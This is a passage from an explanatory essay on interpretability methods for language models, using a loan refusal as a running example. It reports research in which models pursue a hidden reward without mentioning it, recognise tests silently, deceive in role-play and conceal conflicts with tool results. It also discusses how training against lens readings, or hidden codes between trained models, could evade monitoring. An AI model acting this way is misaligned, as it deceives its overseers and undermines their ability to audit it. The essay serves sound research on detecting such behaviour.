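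They then group the remaining features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the groups include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The main path runs from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The graph describes only the copy, so the last step is to test it on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if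 it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

In these interventions, the researchers set features to a negative multiple of their original value, which is a stronger change than removing them. Some effects on other features match the graph automatically, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers fixed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

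### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were the successes. The share would probably be lower for loan applications, because they are much longer than the one-sentence prompt about Dallas.

Tracing fails partly because of error terms. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph's influence on the output can be traced from the prompt through identifiable features. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, the share was 61%. The other 39% began in error terms and could not be traced back any further.

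Error terms can make up much more of the graph when the text is unusual. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. At the scrambled words, nearly everything in the graph was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The woman's letter has only a few mistakes, but some applicants write much less standard English. If the errors grow as writing gets further from standard English, the method will work least well for the people most exposed to a bias against informal writing.

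Because attention is frozen, a graph also can't explain why the model moved information between positions in the text, only show what it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with three dates as options. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at the option labelled B without explaining how the model had picked out 1945. In the loan case, attention can connect "those months" in the letter to the employment dates on the form. A graph could show that the dates affected the recommendation, but not why the model looked them up. The research group OpenMOSS has since added interpretable attention to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of language models, offers this for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

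The graphs also show only active features by default, but inactive features can matter, for example in the mechanism behind some false answers.

Tracing a model's computation also takes a lot of work. Researchers call a set of connected units that produces a behaviour a circuit. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding one took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains only one token. If the lender's model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning before "refuse", the graph for that word may lead mostly to the model's own sentence about high repayments. The researcher would need more graphs to find out where that sentence came from. At three hours each, graphs for 20 of the tokens would take 60 hours.

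Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it would very likely miss the important computation in many cases. If a developer says it traced a refusal and found no sign of bias, that is therefore weak evidence that there was none. A positive finding from a graph, confirmed by intervening on the model, deserves much more weight.

### The return to neurons

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, and the transcoder's inaccuracies create the error terms. In 2026 several researchers went back to using neurons, which are parts of the original model and need no extra training.

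Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". Earlier comparisons had used the combined output of each MLP, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Using each neuron's activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders, and it took one backward pass through the model instead of ten. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200 neurons active as usual and the rest fixed at their averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb.

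They also found a circuit for the Dallas question, in which small sets of neurons handled steps such as identifying the state a city is in. But these behaviours are simple, and there is no reason to expect 100 neurons to account for a loan recommendation.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more broadly that researchers have misread the classic examples of superposition. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Roughly another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

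Cammarata proposes that a neuron's job grows by association during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher includes. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

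*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives Goodfire's more technical evidence, from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied. Given only the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which makes for an easier test than telling apart two letters about the same employment gap.

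In November, Anthropic published its own study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", although it looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

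The older view that neurons are polysemantic still appears in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an August paper also from Anthropic. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that the two positions could be reconciled if the compression takes place in the shared activations that neurons read from and write to, rather than in the neurons themselves. In that case, a researcher could understand single neurons and still need other tools to read a whole activation.

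The results may also be less encouraging for large models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if each of those neurons has a clear function, there would be far more of them to interpret.

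Returning to neurons mainly reduces the work needed to produce an explanation. Researchers can start as soon as they have a model's weights, without first training millions of features, and they avoid the error terms of an imperfect copy. Coverage improves less. The method of Arora and colleagues also freezes attention, so it leaves the same gap as earlier methods. For a known question, probes still seem better. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

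### Describing graphs automatically

Software can now do some of the grouping and naming. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) record which input tokens activate each neuron in a graph and which output tokens that neuron makes more likely. They then group neurons with similar records. One language model writes several descriptions of each group, a second model predicts the group's behaviour from each description, and the software keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions.

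On questions like the one about Dallas, the automatic descriptions predicted what activated a group about as well as human labels did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. The descriptions were better than the labels at predicting a group's effect on the output, at 0.81 against 0.65. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups by hand.

A description of a group of features may predict well but still be wrong about what the group causes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, therefore tested automatically generated groups by intervening on them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. For each of 49 states, they tried to change the model's answer for the capital to "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with human-made groups and none with random features.

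Across all pairs of states, the method redirected 73% of answers about capitals. The rate was 78% for questions about which author created a fictional character, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. These questions all have short, known answers, so the researchers could tell when a swap had worked. A loan refusal is harder to check because nobody knows in advance which internal steps should lead to it.

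Automation could still save a lot of time. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. At that rate, no lender could have people trace every refusal, but software might pick out the few graphs that deserve a closer look. Those graphs would still need to be tested by intervention, and even a circuit that passes may not be the only valid explanation.

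### Who can do this work

All these methods require access to the model's weights, because the researcher has to read activations and usually change them. The model's developer can do this, as can an outside researcher with access from the developer, or a lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. A lender that pays for answers through an API can't read or change the activations.

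Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that builds attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and people can explore the graphs on Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have worked together to repeat and extend the original results. Software is no longer the main obstacle, but a lender would still need someone who can read the graphs and design the interventions.

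Studying an open model doesn't explain why a different, rented model refused a request. It is also unclear whether the general findings carry over. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished architectures, except perhaps the companies that build them, though some of the work probably transfers.

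The lender can ask the developer to run the tests instead. While negotiating the written agreement on technical access that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, the lender could ask the developer to train a formality probe, remove the probe's direction from the activations for a few hundred old applications, and report how often the recommendation changed. The lender would learn whether writing style is likely to affect its decisions, and the developer could keep its weights secret. But a supervisor who doubted the result could not repeat the experiment without access to the weights.

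## Translating internal states into text

A probe produces one number, and an attribution graph can take an expert hours to read. Some newer methods produce words instead, so a loan officer or a lawyer could read the result without special training. These methods need the same access to activations, so the developer would usually have to run them. Readable results bring a new risk, because a wrong translation can be as fluent as a correct one.

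### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on conversations in which they already know the answer, for example because an instruction told the other model to bring up quantum mechanics. The trained oracle could then take an activation from the woman's letter and answer a question such as "Does the model think the writer is a native speaker?"

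The oracles' answers are not yet dependable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their test scores by 10%. The oracles also confabulated confidently. When the researchers asked one about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. The researchers deliberately kept the training simple, so better oracles are probably possible.

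The oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. If someone asks whether a letter's writer is a native speaker, "no" is plausible for any letter with mistakes, whatever the activation contains. And the oracle can only answer questions that someone thinks to ask.

### A verbalizer and a reconstructor

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question about them. Anthropic's researchers, who published the method in May 2026, build it from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

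The verbalizer works from a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. It writes a few short passages, less than 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It reads the description $z$ and produces a rebuilt activation $\hat h$. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original $h$ and the rebuilt version small:

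$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

Two copies of the model can't do this without further training. The verbalizer has never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a token, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The summaries are another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

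The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and a description receives a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor can reproduce the original activation from it. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's language drifts from what it was after the warm start.

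Nothing in this procedure rewards a description for being true or readable. The researchers rely on the warm start and the penalty to keep the text in ordinary language, and on the reconstruction to keep it tied to the activation. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

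The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the scores of the paper's autoencoders to between 0.6 and 0.8.

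At a score of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always produced the average activation. Taking the square root gives about 0.55, so a rebuilt activation is typically more than half as far from the original as the average activation is. The score also doesn't measure which information is missing. It is averaged over many texts, and about 95% of the training text for the Claude models resembled ordinary pretraining data, so reconstructions of activations from loan applications could be better or worse than the score.

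The score measures distances between lists of numbers, so 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. A description with several false statements can still lead the reconstructor to numbers close to the originals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to find out whether descriptions become more informative as the score rises. One test checked whether a description reveals facts about the user that the conversation implies. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

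### A reading that led to faulty training data

The best example of the method's usefulness comes from a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The researchers read descriptions of the activations at different points in the conversation and found references to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

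They then counted references to languages in five conversations that each ended in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have concluded, on very little evidence, that the user's "real" language was not English.

This suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. Training on such examples would have rewarded the model for guessing a user's native language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

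Nobody had to trust the descriptions to accept the result, because the malformed examples could be inspected directly. Questioning an activation oracle probably would not have led to the same discovery, since nobody suspected beforehand that the model was guessing native languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) mentions other uses in safety testing, such as looking for signs that a model knows it is being tested, or auditing a model with a hidden motive.

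### Hidden codes and false claims

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, they could develop a private code. For instance, the order of the verbalizer's sentences might carry information that a human reader would not notice. The text would then look like an explanation, but the reconstructor would be relying on something other than the meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contain a hidden code by changing their form without changing their meaning. The reconstruction score fell only slightly when they shuffled a description's points, paraphrased it or translated it into French, and the drop did not grow over training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the score more, but those changes also remove information. This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions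 do not yet contain an important hidden code, though the researchers think one would probably develop with enough further training.

False claims are a more immediate problem. The researchers used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to pick out the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them against it. The descriptions contained false claims at what the paper calls a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention.

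This pattern was common. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names and especially quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The reward probably explains part of this. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction most, but removing a false claim on the right subject harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. Naming the wrong Korean source still helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history, so inventing a source lowers the verbalizer's reward only slightly.

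A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. If descriptions at eight of ten positions in the woman's letter mention a non-native speaker, the developer should take that seriously. If only one mentions a brother in Lisbon, the developer can check the letter and will probably find no mention of one.

But the letter can't confirm or refute a claim about how the model interpreted it, such as "the model finds this applicant unreliable". The tests of false claims cover only statements about the text. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer from "loan application, high repayments" what a lender would usually think, and describe that instead of what the activation contains. It receives only one activation at a time, which limits such guessing but doesn't rule it out.

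In a forum comment, Viswanath quotes Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, as saying he is not confident enough in these autoencoders to treat their output as ground truth. Viswanath also reports a more favourable test, in which an autoencoder named concepts deliberately added to the activations and made no false identifications in four kinds of control. Those cases were artificial, however, and ordinary activations have no known answer to check the output against.

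### Editing a planned rhyme

A description can accurately report an internal state that has no effect on what the model does next. The reconstructor can be used to test this, because it can turn an edited description back into a change to the model's activations, and researchers can then check whether the model's behaviour changes.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" throughout the description. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results, $\Delta$, to the model's activation at that point:

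$$h \rightarrow h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta=\hat h_{\text{edited}}-\hat h_{\text{original}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in this model.

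The experiment shows that the description captured something that influenced the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model represented the plan in the form described, since pushing activations towards "mouse" might just make that word more likely. A related experiment on rewards avoided this problem by editing words that did not name the answer. Possible causes of the failures include an imperfect reconstruction and a plan stored mainly at another layer or across several tokens.

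### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It gives a ranked list of the words that an activation tends to make the model write, either now or later, and doesn't need a second model to generate text.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the activation in the final layer, at the same position or a later one $t'$. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average the Jacobians over many positions and a thousand prompts:

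$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, which stands in for all the remaining layers, and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The function "norm" rescales the numbers, and the matrix $W_U$ turns them into scores for tokens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so treats a middle layer as if it used the final layer's format. The logit lens works well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers. The averaging in the new lens picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one text.

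The words can reveal the model's assessment before it writes an answer. When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the list contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still reading the message. When the dose was 1,000 mg, the list contained "safe" and "safely". In the loan case, a developer could check whether words such as "risk" appeared while the model was reading the letter.

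The lens takes little compute to run, and its output can't contain an invented quotation because it produces only single tokens. The restriction to single tokens is also its main limitation. The lens can't output a phrase such as "informal English" as one item, and a list containing "risk", "father" and "gap" doesn't show which of these the model connected. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and they mostly show the next token in the last few layers. Even in the layers in between, some lists make no sense to a human reader.

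### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens by changing the activations it reads. Each token has its own direction in the activations, so they could swap the strengths of two directions and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

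Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also ran a harder test of whether the same swap works for different questions, so that replacing France with China changes the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

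The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, can represent. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, yet it seems to matter a great deal for reasoning. In another set of 90 questions, the researchers used a separate method to find the representation of each middle step, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest, which held most of the variance, changed it as intended in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response.

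This makes an autoencoder's score of 0.7 harder to interpret. If less than a tenth of the variance can carry the step that decides an answer, that step could easily be in the 30% that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space, however. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In a broader experiment, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position. Accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still classify a text's sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical.

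Those last two results matter to a lender. The model's reaction to the tone or grammar of a letter may be the sort of automatic processing that leaves no trace in the lens, so the absence of a word like "informal" from the list is weak evidence that the letter's style made no difference.

### What outsiders doubt

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to respond, and in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) accept much of the evidence. Nanda, one of the contributors, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and is persuaded that models store intermediate results as the paper describes. Nanda expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses, because it will produce many false positives and miss important things, and would not be surprised if it failed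 to help in any given investigation. *J-Space* (2026) applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B in a smaller check, and "spiders" ranked first in three middle layers for a similar sentence about webs. This check did not include swaps.

There is more doubt about the "global workspace" in the title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The term comes from a theory of how the brain shares information among specialised systems. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, say it predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly and all-or-nothing, which has yet to be fully demonstrated in the model. Other contributors point out that the paper doesn't identify any specialised systems for a workspace to connect. The paper states that its results don't settle whether Claude is conscious.

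The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects that the lens is built from what a model is disposed to say, so it is unsurprising that the model can report what the lens finds. This is a fair objection to the reporting experiments, but it is weaker against the spider example, because the way the lens is built does not guarantee that changing an unspoken word will change the next step of the reasoning. The essay also cites an early analysis of open models, by someone outside Anthropic, that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. That result is a good reason to check which layers give useful readings before applying the lens to a new model.

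### From a reading to an explanation

Suppose the developer runs an autoencoder on the woman's application, and most descriptions near the end of her letter mention a poorly educated writer. These descriptions are useful, but they don't yet explain the refusal. They could be wrong, and even if they are right, the model may have encoded her style without using it in the decision. The verbalizer also samples its text, so a second run would produce different descriptions.

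The lender should therefore treat the description as a hypothesis and test it by comparing refusal rates for the original letter and for a version in formal English. If the rates hardly differ, the lender has found no large effect of her wording, regardless of the description. Anthropic similarly reads descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

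A regulator who asks what procedure the lender applied needs the result of that test. The file can include the descriptions as the reason for running the test, but they shouldn't be the only evidence, partly because they are so easy to believe. A sentence like "the model distrusts this applicant's account" sounds like testimony, but it was generated by a second model trained to help a third reconstruct a list of numbers.

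The computation required also limits how often anyone can do this. If the lender's model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning, describing the activation at each token could take about 750,000 tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens needs far less computation, so a developer could run it on every application and use the autoencoder only on the few that look suspicious.

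### Training against the readings

A developer that dislikes the lens's readings might train the model until they improve, for example by penalising it whenever the lens shows "uneducated" on a loan application. The model might then stop judging applicants by their English, but it would get the same reward if it represented that judgement in a form the lens doesn't detect.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that training can change the readings without targeting them. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In situations where an agent had faked a software bug, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens. Removing the directions for these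 words raised the score to 0.22, so on this test the new readings reflected a real change in how the model worked.

The connection was weaker in a second test, where the model played roles with hidden instructions to deceive. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the ethical words raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement probably came from changes that those words didn't capture. Harmful changes could also be missing from the readings, especially if training rewarded the model for keeping them out. An autoencoder might not help, because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the trained model and could inherit the same tendency to leave things out.

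A developer that trains on readings therefore also needs a test that it keeps out of training, such as the comparison between formal and informal letters. If "uneducated" no longer appears in the lens readings but informal letters still lead to more refusals, the training has removed the warning but not the bias.

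## Checking whether an explanation is true

Every method described so far can produce a convincing but wrong explanation, and auditors have no correct one to compare it with. They can still test an explanation by working out what else should happen if it is true, then checking whether it does. The woman's file gives high repayments as the reason for refusal, but an auditor might suspect that her informal English mattered more.

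### Predicting new cases

A true explanation should predict how the model handles applications that nobody used to develop the explanation. The auditor should write down the predictions before running the model, because almost any result can seem to fit an explanation afterwards.

The test cases have to be ones where the rival explanations predict different results. Both predict a refusal for the application as the woman sent it. If repayments are the cause, the model should still refuse her when her letter is in formal English, and approve her when her total repayments fall from 41% to 30% of her pay. If the letter is the cause, the model should approve her in the first case and refuse her in the second.

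The predictions also need to be compared with a baseline. If the model refuses 70% of applicants, someone who always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time, so an explanation that lets people correctly predict 72% of decisions has added almost nothing.

Researchers can test predictions even about states they can't observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. If the translations were reliable, such signs should become rarer when test questions look more like ordinary requests. The researchers had the questions in eleven tests rewritten this way, and the signs became rarer or stayed equally common in every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

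### Changing the supposed cause

An explanation can predict a model's decisions well even if it names the wrong cause, because that cause may be correlated with the real one. If loan applicants who write informally also tend to have high repayments, an explanation based on writing style and one based on repayments will both predict most decisions correctly. To tell them apart, the auditor has to change one supposed cause while holding the other fixed, either in the application or in the model's activations. Before making the change, the auditor should use the explanation being tested to predict the direction and rough size of the effect.

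In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers edited these descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the edit to change the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, as the explanation predicted.

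Interventions can wrongly count against a correct explanation or support a false one, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. A model may have backup routes to the same output, so removing a component that helped produce it may change nothing. An artificial change can also activate a route that the model doesn't normally use, and the output then changes as predicted even though the explanation is wrong. This second error is more dangerous because the test appears to confirm the explanation.

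### Trying the method where there is nothing to find

The dead salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put one in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where activity seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many places that some matched by chance, and they did not correct for this. Likewise, an auditor who tests 200 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten false findings.

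*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the experiment with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The model read 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe on its activations distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with some success. Although the model had learned nothing, its random calculations preserved traces of the words, which the probe could use.

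A developer should therefore run the same method on a random copy of the model. Suppose a formality probe sorts 92% of letters correctly on the lender's model and 85% on the random copy. Only the difference of seven percentage points can reflect anything the model learned. Cheaper controls include shuffling the labels and rotating the activations at random. If the real result beats $B$ random versions, the smallest p-value that the test can give is

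$$p=\frac{1}{B+1}$$

so 20 random versions are enough to get below 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a random control in the experiment with odd numbers. Random changes to the activations produced fewer odd answers than the edited descriptions did.

A lender that rents its model can't randomise the weights, but it can run a placebo test by making as many changes to the letter as in the formal version while keeping the English informal. If refusals fall as far as they did with the formal version, formality was probably not the reason.

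### Comparing independent methods

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two language models trained on the same descriptions may well share their errors. Editing the model's input and removing a direction from its activations are much less alike, so agreement between them is stronger evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two methods on a case where Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. They had rigged the tool to return 492 for a calculation instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The first method, an autoencoder that produces descriptions, suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The second, an attribution graph, also showed features for a number ending in 91 while the model was reading the question.

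If the methods disagree, the auditor should report the disagreement and look for its cause. Picking the more convenient result would make the comparison worthless.

### Rewording and resampling

The last check is to repeat the test after changing details that shouldn't matter. Some methods can give different explanations for the same application, as SHAP can when its random seed changes. The model's behaviour can also vary. In the experiment with odd numbers, its answers depended on the size of the reward and other small details of the prompt, and the researchers struggled to reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public API. Their explanation may be correct for the original set-up but not apply elsewhere.

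In the loan example, the auditor could reword the lender's instructions without changing their meaning. If the informal letter adds 50 percentage points to the refusal rate under one wording and 5 under another, the explanation should give both figures, because the lender's wording is part of the cause.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

More than one explanation may pass every check. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can likewise determine a single explanation of a network. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively.

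The main example was a small neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both ways always give the same answer, so finding out which one the network uses would require examining its internal computation.

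The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. They then found an average of about 536 consistent ways per circuit to read each neuron as a simple logical step, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

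Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond four functions made little further difference. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

These networks are tiny, and nobody can run the same search on a language model. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, which might leave less room for rival explanations, but it is also much larger. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. This seems a fair demand.

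The loan model could have a similar problem. Suppose one circuit leads to "refuse" from the repayments and another from the informal English, and each is enough by itself. A researcher who finds the first circuit can show that it reproduces the refusal, and may stop there. But the correct explanation is that either factor would have been enough, so a lender that mentions only the repayments has left out the informal English.

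### Useful without being unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. It argues that researchers should show that a method beats simpler alternatives such as prompting and still works under other settings and random seeds.

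This reply works well for some readers. If the model reliably approves the woman when her existing repayments are 500 euros, she can use that information whichever circuit produced the result. The reply works less well for a regulator who asks whether her English counted against her, because one rival explanation may imply that it did and another that it didn't. A test of usefulness also needs a random comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical view but warns that without such a comparison, the test can still reward a meaningless explanation.

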